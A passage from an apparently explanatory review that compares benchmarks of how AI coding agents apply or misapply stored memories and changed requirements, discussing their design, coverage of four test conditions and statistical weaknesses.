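Agents can misapply a record even after retrieving it. In *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-8B with three memory systems, 61 to 62 percent of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. Qwen3-8B's weakness may partly explain the contrast with the *MemFail* results, but the tasks also differ. *MemFail* mostly requires a model to repeat or combine stored facts, while many *MemSyco-Bench* tasks require it to recognise that a memory should not affect the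 answer. Avoiding Redis needlessly is an error of the second kind, so good results on recall questions give little assurance that an agent will not make it.

Inspection can also find errors that do not affect the result. In one *MemFail* example, the system retrieved a memory about fortune cookies for a question about the colour of blood, but the model answered correctly from general knowledge. Supplying the correct record by hand avoids this problem because it measures how much a repair would change the agent's choices, though unlike inspection, it requires further runs.

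The conditional questions resemble two of the four test conditions, because the stated condition is met in some questions and not in others. But in the easier set, the right answer is "no" for 68 of 100 questions, so a system that always answered "no" would score 68 percent. Scoring the "yes" and "no" questions separately would reveal this.

### Rules spread over many sessions

Rakotonirina and colleagues built a dataset called MemoryCode, in which a mentor gives a new employee coding rules over up to 100 sessions, mixed with irrelevant conversation. Some rules change, so the required prefix for function names might go from "g_" to "h_". The model then has to write code that follows the current rules without a reminder.

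GPT-4o followed a rule almost every time when it received the rule alone. Its accuracy fell to 30 percent on histories of more than 15 sessions, and all the tested models fell to about 10 percent as histories approached 100 sessions. These 2024 scores are badly out of date, but the method is still useful. The researchers also gave Command R+ only the chain of rules and updates, to separate finding the rules from applying them. It did only slightly better, so its main difficulty was working out which rules were current.

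MemoryCode includes runs without a rule and runs with a rule that applies, but no tasks outside a rule's scope. Its updates partly cover the condition in which a rejection is withdrawn, but they usually replace one rule with another instead of making a rejected option available again. The model receives all the sessions as one text, so the main test does not involve a memory store.

SWE-Bench-CL is closer to ordinary programming. Joshi and colleagues arranged 273 issues from eight Python projects into sequences, so that an agent could apply lessons from one issue to the next. They propose comparing agents with and without memory, and measuring how much earlier tasks help with later ones and how much the agent forgets. Their first trial used older models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash. Success rates were generally below 8.5 percent, and memory made little difference or slightly lowered them.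 The testing software did not fit the new dataset, so Joshi and colleagues consider the results inconclusive.

Even if its software worked, SWE-Bench-CL would only compare agents with and without memory. It does not separate records that apply from those that don't, and the solutions to its issues have little in common, so an agent would rarely face the same rejected approach twice. Its forgetting score also treats retention as good in every case, so it would not penalize an agent that keeps avoiding Redis after the hosting plan that ruled it out has changed.

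### Requirements that somebody cancels

*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) mainly studies the withdrawn condition. It takes five changes from real software projects and gives each one several request histories that end with the same requirements in force. One history states the requirements directly, while in others somebody first asks for something different and then replaces or cancels that request. The agent sees the whole history before it starts, and a program tests the finished code.

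In one task, a program that looks up secrets such as passwords must raise an error if a required secret is missing, but not if an optional one is. One agent got this right when asked for it directly. When the history began with a request for different behaviour and a later request replaced it, the same agent kept part of the old behaviour and failed.

Average success rates did not reveal such failures. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi-K2.7-Code, each ran in two agent programs. They succeeded in 78.8 percent of runs with the direct request and in 78.7 percent across four other histories. But when Wu and colleagues matched the runs, 35 of 100 cases that had succeeded with the direct request failed with at least one of the other histories. Successes elsewhere offset those failures in the averages.

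The 35 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because each case had four further chances to fail. If each run has a 10 percent chance of failing, at least one of four will fail in 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent, of cases. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their controls provide no baseline for this count. Repeating the requirements led to 19 failures, cancelling a request to 13, and replacing one to 8. The study therefore doesn't show that cancelled requirements are especially hard for agents. A test of the job queue should include a second set of runs without the record, to measure how often the agent's choice changes by itself.

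SpecPath covers both active and withdrawn requirements, and the direct request serves as a comparison without the obsolete rule. It has no tasks outside a rule's scope, and it runs entirely in one session.

### Tests that come close to all four

Among newer tests, Xiang and colleagues' benchmark is the broadest. It includes memories that should shape the answer, preferences the user has since changed, and memories that are out of scope for the task. For example, a user's preference for concise writing should not shorten a team report that has detailed requirements. But the benchmark covers users' beliefs and preferences, not failed approaches. Only its factual questions have a baseline without memory, so nobody can tell how the model would have answered the questions about scope without it.

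Its results illustrate why a test needs to measure both errors. An instruction to use memory only when appropriate raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy by 31.6 points on conflicts between memory and evidence when the model had the full conversation. The same instruction lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the memory was valid and useful, a drop that testing only the conflicts would have missed.

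*MemDev-Bench* (2026) uses real repository histories. Its baseline is 76 tasks that the agent solved in all three runs without memory, so failures on those tasks with memory are probably caused by the memory. *MemDev-Bench* inspected the failed runs from five memory systems and traced 115 failures to memory. Agents followed memories whose assumptions did not fit the task, applied them too widely, or kept following them despite evidence to the contrary. These errors would also make an agent avoid Redis needlessly, although the memories in the benchmark are not specifically about rejected approaches.

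The table shows which conditions each benchmark covers.

| Benchmark | No record | Record applies | Out of scope | Reason withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryCode, Rakotonirina and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| SWE-Bench-CL, Joshi and colleagues | Yes | Not separated | No | No |
| SpecPath, Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *MemFail* | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MemSyco-Bench, Xiang and colleagues | One task type | Yes | Yes | Yes |

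Nakayashiki's discount experiment, STALE and PACMI focus on outdated records. No published benchmark appears to cover all four conditions for rejected approaches. This fits the wider pattern in Ding and colleagues' survey, which found more research on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on controlling or discarding it.

A team can run the test on its own records without waiting for a benchmark. The worked example needs six cells, or 600 runs, which would be expensive if every agent rebuilt the queue. Stopping each agent once it states its plan would make the test much cheaper. Some runs should still continue to the end, because an agent that plans to keep PostgreSQL may switch to Redis when its first attempt to speed up the queue fails.
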